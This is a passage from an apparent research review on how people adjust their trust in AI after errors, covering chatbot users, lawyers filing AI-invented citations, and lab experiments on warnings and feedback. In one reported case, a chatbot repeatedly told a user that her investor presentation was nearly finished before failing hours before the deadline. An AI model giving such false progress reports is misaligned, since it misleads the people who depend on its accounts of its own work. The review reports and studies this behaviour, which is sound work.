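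Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Around the time of each alert, the drivers looked away from the road and did other things more often than before. They had learned how quickly they needed to nudge the wheel to stop the alarms, so the fall in escalations did not mean that they had become more attentive.

These recordings are more useful than a list of accidents in one respect, because they include the hours when nothing went wrong. But they don't show what drivers believed. A driver who has watched the car steer well for two weeks may look away more only because they have correctly learned that it rarely fails. The studies were also far too small to show how many crashes these lapses in attention would cause.

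### Chatbot users who kept going after an error

People do not necessarily use a chatbot less after it makes errors. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily AI users in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. Participants recorded short videos about their experiences with AI and then gave interviews of about two hours at home or at work. Many felt that AI had made them more capable, and these participants seldom changed how they used it after an error, even a serious one.

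One user, whom the researchers call Rhonda, was a business owner in her thirties. She asked a chatbot to build an investor presentation on a short deadline, and it said it would. She checked on its progress several times, and each time it replied that the work was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting it failed, and she had to make the presentation herself. She angrily wrote to the chatbot that she couldn't deal with it, but she never thought of giving it up. She credited AI with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult, and felt that it had taken her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%.

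Rhonda had accepted several false assurances that the work was nearly done, and she discovered the problem when the deadline arrived. Many false answers have no deadline to expose them.

An American medical student in the same study had asked a chatbot for investment advice and noticed only after a long exchange that it had made up a key figure. The episode did not make him more cautious. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. Because he had so little trust in AI, a questionnaire about trust would have made him look like a careful user, even though he had worked with the false figure for some time.

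It can also be sensible to keep using a chatbot after an error. A salesman whom the researchers call Teddy said that AI was worth the risk if errors were rare and he expected them to do little damage. His reasoning is close to the calculation in the first section, but he did not mention how likely he was to notice the errors. Nothing in his interview shows that he misjudged the odds.

Beacock and colleagues recruited people who used chatbots every day, so they could not interview anyone who had given up on chatbots after a bad error. Google funded the study and employs several of the researchers. The study also covers how much people used AI in more detail than how often they checked it. Rhonda, for example, could use a chatbot as much as ever but never again leave a presentation to it.

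### Blaming the prompt

Some users blame themselves for a chatbot's errors. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, analysed questionnaires from 152 school students in Shanghai and interviewed 15 of them, aged 16 to 19. Fourteen of the 15 had received bad answers, including invented references for an essay and distorted accounts of Chinese literature and history. Many blamed how they had used the chatbot and tried to improve their prompts. One student said that after repeated wrong answers she would open a new chat and rephrase her question.

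An explanation like this lets a person accept that an error happened and still expect none next time. If a student thinks her clumsy wording caused the mistake, she can believe that she has prevented the next one by learning to word her questions better. She may still think that chatbots often make mistakes for people who don't know how to use them, but her estimate of her own risk falls.

Suppose a user has noticed ten wrong answers out of 100 and blames eight on wording she has since improved. She will expect to notice two in the next 100. If her wording caused only one of the ten, she should expect nine.

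Better wording sometimes produces better answers, so her explanation has some basis. But if she rewords a question until the answer looks right, she removes only the errors she can recognise. Noticing the first error may even reassure her, since it shows that she can catch mistakes.

Some people who blame themselves do not think highly of their own ability. Beacock and colleagues describe Lila, an American who repeatedly revised the same work email with ChatGPT and then berated herself for wasting time. She believed that whatever ChatGPT wrote was much better than anything she could write. If she accepts a wrong answer, it is probably because she overrates the AI.

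After a run of bad answers, the Shanghai students also tended to ask fewer questions of the same kind, without losing faith in the chatbot as a whole. If the chatbot really is worse at those questions, this is a step towards calibrated reliance. Qiu and colleagues relied on students' memories and did not record their chats, so we don't know how often students did this or whether they avoided the right questions.

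### Invented citations in court

Lawyers had unusually clear warning that AI can invent cases. In 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers who had cited cases made up by ChatGPT, and the story spread around the world. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalled hoping that it would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, a hope he now called naive. Fortune (2025) reported at least 139 further instances in the two years after the incident, some in briefs from prominent national firms.

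Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, maintains a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. He generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on it. On 23 November 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334.

The number of new cases may now be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better AI models and tools. However, *Commit or Abstain? (2026)* cites a test in which eight generations of ChatGPT models showed no consistent fall in invented citations, though the most recent model the paper names, GPT-5.1, dates from 2025.

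Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. At the end of December 2025, Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave his total as 712. Subtracting the four figures for 2026 from his current total leaves 944 cases from earlier years, so he seems to have added roughly 230 older cases during 2026, about a third as many as he had already found. If he is as late in finding this year's cases, the third quarter's count could end up close to the first's.

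Many of the people in these cases are not lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) classifies 64% of its 100 entries as people or companies representing themselves and 18% as lawyers or their teams. Lee points out that these shares do not show which group makes such errors more often, because nobody knows how many people in each group use AI. Some of the entries are only suspected cases of AI use.

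Charlotin's total also can't be turned into an error rate, because the number of filings prepared with AI is unknown. The 2,334 cases would be about one in 430 if people had used AI in a million filings, and about one in 21 if they had used it in 50,000. Courts also miss some invented citations, which would raise the true rate. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." A lawyer who thinks an invented citation is unlikely to get past him may therefore be right, despite the long list of lawyers who were caught.

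### What lawyers said they had believed

Court records sometimes contain a lawyer's own account of what went wrong. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama dealt with five false citations in two motions from the law firm Butler Snow. A partner had asked ChatGPT for cases to support two arguments and did not look up the cases. He told the court that he knew about the firm's limits on AI and had broken them.

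According to ABA Journal's *AI-hallucinated cases end up in more court filings*, he wanted support for what he thought was a well-established legal position. This belief could have misled him even if it was correct, because a lawyer who is sure of the law expects supporting cases to exist and has little reason to suspect a citation that seems to confirm what he already knows.

Habit may also have played a part. The partner had used ChatGPT since about March 2024, first to look up diets, family trips and colleges, and later for background research on a witness and on prison policies. Mistakes in such tasks often do little harm or go unnoticed. The firm, Butler Snow, gave a simpler explanation in its response to the court, describing counsel as "tempted by the convenience" of AI. The lawyer who filed the motions did not know that ChatGPT had been used. His mistake was to trust a colleague,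 since he did not usually check citations that his supervisors added.

Other lawyers have given a wide range of reasons. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collected statements from court records:

- A lawyer in California said he had not known that AI frequently invents legal sources. If so, his general belief was wrong, and a warning might have helped.
- A lawyer in Washington, DC, had never had a problem with the AI tool of the legal publisher Lexis, and ignored its warning to check citations.
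- A lawyer in Indiana had three days to file a brief, gave the drafting to a paralegal and had no time to review it carefully.
- A lawyer in Louisiana did check her citations, but with an AI-assisted research tool that she had mistaken for an ordinary database.

The lawyers most often blamed their assistants. All of them had a reason to choose an explanation that would please a judge, such as ignorance or illness rather than indifference. Still, the Louisiana lawyer's mistake is easy to understand. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which specialised legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

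In the Delaware case of *Leiske v. Kidd*, the lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had taken several courses on AI ethics, according to Markus Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. Ignorance cannot explain this lapse, but he may have known the risk of errors well and expected his colleagues to catch them.

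The day after the other side told the court about the invented quotations, he filed a corrected brief. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) noted in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that he had only removed the quotation marks and left the false descriptions of the cases in place. He also insisted that the cases supported his arguments. If he was sincere, he had accepted that some of the AI's text was false but still assumed that the rest was sound.

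### Larger penalties and the decision to check

Courts have responded with harsher penalties. The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. According to the legal newspaper Daily Journal, she reasoned that there would be fewer such cases if fines and embarrassment worked. But fines could have deterred many lawyers even as the cases multiplied, because the number of lawyers using AI may have grown, and courts never see the lawyers whom a fine persuaded to check.

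Charlotin records harsher outcomes in 2026. The Supreme Court of Alabama imposed costs of $17,200 in one case, and the Supreme Court of Georgia barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch that its citations are not fabricated, and the State Bar of California has proposed a duty to verify them.

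The effect of a larger penalty depends on how likely a lawyer thinks he is to incur it. Suppose that checking a brief takes 20 minutes of his time, worth $100, that 10% of unchecked briefs contain an invented case, and that courts notice half of these. An unchecked brief then has a 5% chance of leading to a penalty. If the penalty is $2,500, the expected cost of not checking is $125, so he should check. But if he believes that only one in 200 of his own unchecked briefs would contain an invented case, he will estimate the expected cost at about $6. Even with a penalty of $25,000, his estimate would be only about $63, so he still wouldn't check. Possible damage to his reputation would give him another reason to check, but he would underestimate that risk in the same way.

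A lawyer could also skip the check without making any such calculation, because he is in a hurry or has skipped it many times before. His brief would look the same either way. A record of what he believed would have to come from before the mistake, when he had no penalty to avoid.

There is some evidence that people who have seen invented citations check more. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), 160 of 380 law students said they had seen them several times, and these students rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average. The 80 who said they had never seen one averaged 2.8. Seeing false citations may have taught the first group to check. But students who check more also find more false citations, and those who never check may have seen just as many without noticing. An experiment can separate these explanations because the researcher decides who sees an error.

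## Experiments in which people meet an error

If people discount risks they only hear about, meeting an AI error should change their behaviour more than a warning does. Experiments give this idea some support, but people can learn only from errors they notice, and users of a reliable system may go a long time without meeting one. People who do notice an error may use the system less without getting better at telling its wrong answers from its right ones.

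### Why rare errors teach so little

Suppose an AI system gives a wrong answer 2% of the time and a person uses it 20 times. If each answer is equally likely to be wrong, whatever the others were, the chance that she meets no errors at all is

**0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67**

If 100 people each use a system 20 times and it has a 2% error rate, about 67 will meet no errors, 27 will meet one and 6 will meet two or more. The 27 who meet one error will see an error rate of 5%, two and a half times the true rate. The users' experience is accurate on average, but two thirds of them will have seen only evidence that the system is safe, so it will look better to them than it is.

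Twenty correct answers in a row are weak evidence that a system is safe, because 36% of users would see 20 correct answers in a row from a system that is wrong 5% of the time. At a 2% error rate, a user needs about 35 answers to have a 50% chance of seeing an error and about 150 to have a 95% chance.

These figures assume that she notices every error she meets. If she catches only 30% of them, as in some of the earlier examples, her record will look much cleaner:

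| True error rate | Chance of noticing no errors in 20 uses, if she catches all errors | Chance of noticing no errors in 20 uses, if she catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 89% |
| 10% | 12% | 54% |
| 20% | 1% | 29% |

If an AI gets 10% of its answers wrong and users catch 30% of those errors, more than half of users who read 20 answers would remember them all as good, even though two in 20 are wrong on average.

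Psychologists distinguish *decisions from experience*, in which people learn the odds by trying something repeatedly, from *decisions from description*, in which they read the odds. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared the two in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), a study of 100 students in Haifa. Half read descriptions of pairs of gambles. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, which they could press as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before choosing one to play for real money.

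One pair of options resembles the choice of whether to check an AI answer. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Among students who read the description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned from the buttons.

Students in the second group pressed the buttons a median of only 15 times per pair of gambles, and on average across the problems 78% of students met the rare outcome less often than its probability predicts. All 12 students who had seen the 32-point loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least as often. Students also seemed to give more weight to recent outcomes, since the second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of choices and the first half only 59%. Rare events are seldom recent, so this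 habit also makes people neglect them.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, replied that the effect comes almost entirely from the small samples rather than the students' psychology. When they repeated the experiment with 46 students and also asked them to estimate the probabilities, the estimates were typically within about 6 percentage points of the frequencies the students had seen. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the difference between choices made from experience and from description, but some difference remained even when sampling error was almost absent.

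If Fox and Hadar are mostly right, a user who feels safe after 20 good answers may be accurately describing a misleading experience rather than being too optimistic. For a rare error, reading "2% of answers are wrong" could also make more of an impression than using the system 20 times. Experience teaches more than description only when people meet an error, which is why researchers arrange for them to meet several in a short time.

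### Trainees who were told and trainees who saw

Researchers studied how people respond to errors in automatic decision aids long before chatbots existed. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with university students. At first, students tended to trust the aid. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid and relied on it too little, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the aid did not warrant them. Neither result shows that students had learned to recognise a wrong output.

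*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) directly compares hearing about failures with seeing them. The researchers trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system and later excluded one who had not followed the instructions. An automatic aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training. These students had to write down every fault they found, and the experimenter then told them how well they had done, so nobody could overlook the two failures.

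All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. It later missed another, and finally gave a false diagnosis.

| What the students did | Only told that the aid could fail | Also saw it miss faults |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information per minute while no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
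| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Share of relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Students who had seen the aid miss faults watched the system much more closely when the aid was silent, and they caught most of the faults it overlooked. They had become better at telling good output from bad, because they noticed when silence was wrong. By the second missed fault, the other students had nearly caught up, apparently because they had learned from the first.

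It had no effect on whether students followed wrong advice. Both groups checked diagnoses equally little, and about three quarters of the students carried out the wrong repair. Those who spotted the false diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings on the earlier faults, while those who fell for it had checked 49%. But about a fifth of those who fell for it had looked at every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong, so getting people to check does not always stop them from following wrong advice.

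In an earlier experiment with a similar design, by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006), trainees saw false diagnoses instead of missed alarms. Bahner and colleagues report that these trainees went on to check diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only heard that the aid could fail, but did not watch the system any more closely when no alarm was on. In both experiments, trainees learned to check the function they had seen fail. The 2008 experiment had only two dozen students, so its exact percentages are uncertain, and it could have missed a modest effect on whether students followed false advice.

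### When nobody points out the error

Chatbot users have no experimenter to tell them which errors they missed. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports four experiments that show how much such feedback matters. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In some conditions, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

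With this feedback, people followed the assistant with a good record 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without it, they could not tell when an answer was wrong. They followed the always-wrong assistant 48% of the time and the always-right one 38% of the time, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the two.

The questions were unusually hard to judge. In a trial run, people got 47% of them right, which is about chance. Someone who asks a chatbot about her own job has more to judge its answers by, and may notice an error without being told.

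Even with feedback, people learned more about how reliable the assistant was overall than about whether a particular answer was true. In the fifth conversation of the first experiment, the assistant argued for either a true or a false answer, regardless of how accurate it had been before. After four correct conversations, it shifted people's confidence towards a false answer by 46 points, practically the same as its average of 45 across true and false answers. Across the experiments, true claims were more persuasive than false ones only when people started out very confident in their own answer. Learning how reliable an assistant is overall helps people choose between a good assistant and a bad one. It is less useful to someone with a single chatbot that is usually right, who needs to know which of its answers to doubt.

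People tended to rely heavily on the assistant at first and less after they saw evidence of errors, while good performance did little to raise their reliance further. Participants learned from the feedback both that the assistant had been wrong and that they had believed it. They may have become more careful because they raised their estimate of the assistant's error rate or of their own chance of missing an error, and the experiments do not show which.

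### How many errors, how serious and how recent

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The researchers varied whether it failed on one, three or five of them, and whether the failures were on the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then saw a summary of the results, which made the errors hard to miss.

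Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool. A participant whose bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price paid that price and earned 50 cents if the tool produced the right diagram. Someone who cares only about her average winnings should bid 50 cents multiplied by her chance of success. If the tool made one error in ten tries during the demonstration and she expects it to do as well for her, she should bid 45 cents.

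| Errors seen in ten attempts | Best bid if the tool does equally well again | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

People who saw more errors bid less, but the average bid fell by only about six cents, when the tool's record would justify a fall of 20 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which may explain why bids were low overall. But even if they expected their instructions to work only 60% as well as those in the demonstration, the best bids would be 27, 21 and 15 cents, a fall of 12 cents, which is still about twice the actual fall.

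People used the tool less after seeing more errors, but the experiment doesn't show that they used it more wisely. A participant who had learned where the tool failed would bid low for the kind of diagram it got wrong and high for the rest. Anthis and colleagues based their hypotheses on the average bid, which can't show whether anyone did this.

How serious an error is and when it happens also affect people's trust. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine that they were either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each participant saw an AI system classify 14 images. In most groups it made one mistake, flagging something harmless as dangerous. The mistake was either mild or severe, and it came first, last or at a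 random point.

Trust was lowest when a severe mistake came last, at 2.72 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.35 when a mild mistake came last. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." It makes sense to be more careful with a system whose mistakes do more damage, but less sense for the order to matter, because one mistake in 14 is the same error rate wherever it falls. A 2006 dissertation, *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, had also found that more recent errors went with lower trust and lower estimates of reliability.

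In follow-up comparisons, a late, severe error had a significant effect only in the military scenario. The study had 16 groups of about 23 people each, so it could easily have missed smaller moderator effects. Freel and colleagues measured trust but not reliance, so their results can't show whether participants would have checked more images, ignored the system, or become better at spotting its mistakes.

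### Expecting AI to fail where people fail

What people learn from an error also depends on the kind of error. If a new colleague cannot add two small numbers, it's reasonable to doubt his work on the company accounts. The same reasoning can mislead people about AI, which can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested whether people judge AI as if it were a person.

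One study took 414 problems from school mathematics tests and measured how many people got each one wrong. A version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 solved 82% of them, and it did no better on the problems people found easy than on those they found hard. The 911 participants who predicted its performance gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest, so they were too optimistic about the easiest and too pessimistic about the hardest.

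Participants then saw whether ChatGPT had solved one further problem, and revised their prediction for a different, difficult one. A failure on an easy problem reduced their confidence more than a failure on a hard one. The difference, estimated by regression, was about 5 percentage points for the problems in the study. After a success, the problem's difficulty made a difference of about 13 points. ChatGPT's results were unrelated to how hard people found the problems, so participants should have learned as much from an easy problem as from a hard one.

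More experience might correct this mistake. To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people decide 60 times whether to give a problem to ChatGPT or to a human. They marked easy problems blue and hard ones green, and told people after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was therefore to choose humans for blue problems and the AI for green ones.

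Half of the participants worked with an AI that had a name and appeared to type out its answers. After 60 rounds, 55% of them chose the best policy and 34% chose AI for everything. The other half used the same AI, presented as a "black box" with no human features, and 73% of them chose the best policy while 15% chose AI for everything. This is one of the few experiments that test whether people learn *where* to rely on AI and not only how much. Most participants learned this, and more of them did when the AI had no human features.

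People had a lot of help, because the colours showed which problems belonged together and participants found out immediately whether each choice had worked. But they had little to gain from the best policy. With ten problems of each colour, they would solve 14.4 problems on average by following it and 13.2 by using AI for everything. People might learn faster when mistakes have larger consequences.

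In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux tested how people react to different kinds of errors by Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. Dewey sometimes answers a different question from the one asked. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, answers about where to fit the seat and about baby food are both useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents real errors that other parents had rated as equally useless. About half saw errors that a person might make, and the rest saw stranger ones.

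The stranger errors reduced trust 75% more. Of the parents who saw them, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, Dewey, rather than to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. 1.3% went on to use Dewey, compared with 3.3%, but those are only about 6 and 15 people. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so many of the parents probably gave up a good source of advice because of how its mistakes looked. Nothing in the experiment suggests that they got better at recognising its bad answers.

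Anthis and colleagues had expected a similar result, but found that errors on simple diagrams reduced bids no more than errors on complex ones did. Average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two studies may be compatible. Errors on simple diagrams lowered participants' questionnaire ratings of AI's usefulness more than errors on complex ones did, so they may have changed people's opinions without changing what they would pay. Participants had also seen ten results and a summary, while those in the mathematics study had seen one result. People who know that a tool failed three times in ten have less need to guess its ability from the kind of mistake it made.

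If people learn more from strange errors than from plausible ones, they may learn the least from the errors that do the most harm. A chatbot that recommends baby food will not fool someone who wants a car seat. But she could easily believe a plausible but false answer about car seats, and if she later learns it was false, she may excuse it as a mistake anyone could make.

### A debugging exercise

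Training could also have people search for errors instead of waiting to meet them. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tried this with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants judged each review on their own, saw an AI system's advice and the words that had influenced it most, and then made a final decision. The AI judged 8 of every 10 reviews correctly.

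Between two sets of ten reviews, about three quarters of the participants did a debugging exercise. They judged whether the AI's advice on eight more reviews was right and corrected the highlighted words. After each review, they learned whether the advice had been right and which corrections they had missed. The other participants judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

He and colleagues expected the exercise to make people better at deciding when to follow the AI. Instead, the people who did it got slightly worse:

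| Measure | Before the exercise | After the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were right | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's advice when it was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

If people had simply become more suspicious of the AI, they would have rejected more of both its right and its wrong advice. The last row should then have risen, but it didn't. These figures show no sign that anyone became better at telling right advice from wrong.

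The exercise may have taught people the wrong error rate, because half of its eight examples contained wrong advice, compared with a fifth of the ordinary ones. Participants also had not been relying on the AI too much before the exercise. They already underrated it, estimating that it was right about 5.8 times in ten when the true figure was 8, so they did not need more practice at finding fault with it. They predicted their own results much more accurately, expecting to get 6.6 of the first ten reviews right with the AI's help, when their average across both sets was 6.4.

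The exercise did not appear to help, but it may not have caused the decline. Only the drop in overall accuracy was clearly significant, and when He and colleagues compared changes across all the groups, they found no significant difference between people who had done the exercise and people who had not. Participants spent an average of 51 minutes on the study, so tiredness could explain some of the decline.

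### Does the lesson last, and does it carry over?

Most of these experiments lasted no more than an hour or two. The spacecraft simulation followed people longest after training. Trainees who had seen missed alarms watched the system more closely throughout the first nine faults, with no sign that the effect was wearing off, but they took the test on the same day as the training. None of the experiments with AI systems followed up with participants weeks later to see whether they were checking more.

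The lesson may fade, because people give more weight to recent outcomes, and after an error most users go back to a long run of good answers. At a 2% error rate, errors come 50 uses apart on average, and a user who notices only 30% of them notices one about every 167 uses. Some of Freel and colleagues' participants had already recovered after 13 images. In the social media scenario, people who saw a severe mistake first often said their opinion of the system had improved by the end. Many of the daily AI users described in the previous section carried on much as before after real errors. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, in beginners or in experts.

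Whether people apply a lesson from one task to another seems to depend on whether they see both tasks as tests of the same ability. Bahner and colleagues' trainees treated alarms and diagnoses as separate functions, and a failure in one did not lead them to check the other. Similarly, the students who lived through an earthquake stayed optimistic about fires and floods. But participants who watched ChatGPT fail at one mathematics problem lowered their expectations for quite different problems. Dreyfuss and Raux cite research by Vafa and colleagues in which people used an AI system's performance in mathematics to judge its ability in physics, but not in literature.

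People can therefore generalize too little or too much from an error. A user who catches her chatbot inventing a quotation may start to check quotations but not dates, although it could invent those too. Another user might see a chatbot miscount the letters in a word and stop asking it about chemistry, even though it could be excellent at chemistry.

Comparing people who have used AI before with those who haven't gives a rough idea of what longer experience teaches. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants gave their own answer and then saw an AI suggestion. When the suggestion was different and wrong, 32.3% of those with experience of AI switched to it, compared with 40.2% of those without. When the suggestion was right and their own answer was wrong, 47.1% of experienced participants switched, compared with 51.0% of the others. Experienced participants followed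 the AI less in both cases, but the gap between their switching rates for right and wrong suggestions was wider, at 14.8 points against 10.8. If experience caused this difference, it made people slightly better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. However, people chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have differed from the rest before they met an error.

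## Trials of warnings, risk information and short lessons

Giving people firsthand experience of AI errors takes time and effort, so companies and schools usually tell people about errors instead. ChatGPT and Gemini, for example, display a short notice like "AI can make mistakes". Such a message could raise a user's estimate of how often AI errs, persuade her that she might miss an error herself, or prompt her to check the next answer more carefully. Health researchers have long tried to persuade people that they are personally at risk, and have often failed.

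### Telling people how large a risk is

By the early 1990s, several teams had told people how susceptible they were to a health problem and measured the effects. *Resistance of Personal Risk Perceptions to Debiasing Interventions* (Weinstein and Klein, 2002) reports that a few of these studies led people to take more precautions, but that in others, people's ratings of their own risk did not change, or changed too little to significantly affect their behavior. In studies first published in 1995, Weinstein and Klein presented information about risk factors in different ways, but this did not reduce comparative optimism.

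A list of risk factors may fail because readers look for the ones they don't have. Someone who reads that smoking, obesity and family history raise the risk of heart disease may mainly notice that she doesn't smoke. A warning that chatbots often err on obscure subjects could likewise reassure a user who thinks her questions are ordinary.

Another approach is to tell people how common a problem is. Betts, Abell and Buglass (2023), in *Comparative Optimism and Perceptions of Specific Online Risks*, asked 158 people in the UK, aged 18 to 25, to estimate the chance that they and other groups would experience each of four online risks. Participants then saw the share of people in the UK who had reported each problem in a Microsoft survey, and made their estimates again.

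| Online risk | Rate in the Microsoft survey | Own risk, before and after | Risk to people of the same age, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger trying to collect personal information | 48% | 60% → 54% | 62% → 54% |
| Phishing | 42% | 53% → 47% | 54% → 49% |
| Offensive nicknames | 54% | 48% → 48% | 55% → 54% |
| Unwanted sexual messages | 59% | 51% → 52% | 62% → 60% |

When participants' estimates of their own risk were too high, they lowered them about halfway to the survey figure. When their estimates were too low, they raised them only 6% of the way for nicknames and 13% for sexual messages. Betts and colleagues connect this to earlier research in which people revised their beliefs more after good news than after bad. Participants also continued to rate themselves as safer than most of the other groups, but less safe than their families.

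The study had no group that made the estimates twice without seeing the figures, so some of the changes may have come from answering again. Participants could also reasonably doubt that a national figure applied to them, because most were young women and the survey covered people aged 13 to 74.

If AI users react in the same way, publishing error rates will mostly affect people who overestimate them. A user who thinks 20% of a chatbot's answers are wrong may quickly lower her estimate and check less after reading that the figure is 4%. Another who thinks the figure is 2%, and reads that it is 20%, may decide that the higher rate applies only to other people's questions.

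### Showing people how others behave

Dolinski, Kulesza and colleagues (2021), in *Media intervention program for reducing unrealistic optimism bias*, removed comparative optimism about Covid-19, at least for a few minutes. In three online experiments in Poland in autumn 2020, participants saw material about people who followed or ignored the rules for preventing infection. They then rated their own chance of infection and that of a friend of the same age and gender, from 1 (impossible) to 11 (quite certain).

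In the first experiment, 350 people read either a newspaper-style article or nothing. In the second, 568 people watched either a video of customers in a café or no video.

| Material | Own risk | Friend's risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No article | 5.65 | 6.22 | 0.57 |
| Article about people following the rules | 5.99 | 6.08 | 0.09 |
| Article about people ignoring the rules | 5.44 | 6.21 | 0.77 |
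| No video | 6.43 | 7.14 | 0.71 |
| Video of people following the rules | 5.18 | 5.91 | 0.73 |
| Video of people ignoring the rules | 6.09 | 6.16 | 0.07 |

The gap nearly disappeared among participants who read the article about careful people or watched the video of careless ones. Dolinski and colleagues suggest that the article worked because people read it attentively enough to conclude that others are as careful as they are, and that the video worked because seeing people crowd together without masks gave viewers a vivid sense of danger.

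They tested this in a third experiment with 913 people, using both articles and videos. The gap again depended on whether the people in the videos obeyed the rules, and there was no gap when they broke them. Obedience made no significant difference for the articles, so the video result seems more dependable.

But the video of rule-breakers did not make viewers feel more at risk. They rated their own risk at 6.09, while people who saw no video rated theirs at 6.43. The gap between viewers' ratings of their own risk and their friend's closed because they rated their friend's risk almost a point lower. As in some of the older research, only their belief about other people changed.

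Kulesza, Doliński and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing People to Others Not Following Recommendations Reduces Unrealistic Optimism*, tried the same idea face to face. While 60 participants waited outside a laboratory, each saw three people arrive and either use hand sanitiser as instructed or ignore the instruction. Those who saw people use it rated their own risk at 7.35 on average and a friend's at 8.27. The other group's averages work out at about 6.3 and 6.5. The gap between self and friend was smaller in the second group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Overall risk ratings were significantly lower among people who had watched others ignore the instruction, perhaps because they took the carelessness as a sign that there was little to fear.

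This method would probably work even less well for AI errors. A stranger without a mask can infect a careful person, but a colleague who believes a chatbot's false answer doesn't make anyone else more likely to believe one. Seeing the colleague's mistake might only confirm a user's view that AI errors happen to careless people.

Having people think about their own weaknesses may be more useful. Kulesza and colleagues cite two experiments with 1,330 people, in which those who gave reasons they might be especially exposed to a danger became less optimistic. An AI user could similarly list the subjects in which she wouldn't recognise a false answer, or the times of day when she is too tired to check.

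### More detail than "AI can make mistakes"

Zhou and colleagues tested whether detailed information about AI risks works better than the standard notice. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. A baseline group of 116 saw only the words "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a chat window. The other 384 first read a series of cards, in one of four versions:

| | No explanation of how the risks arise | With an explanation of how the risks arise |
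|---|---|---|
| **General AI risks** | Risk cards | Cards on how chatbots work, then risk cards |
| **Risks of AI in health** | Risk cards | Cards on how chatbots work, then risk cards |

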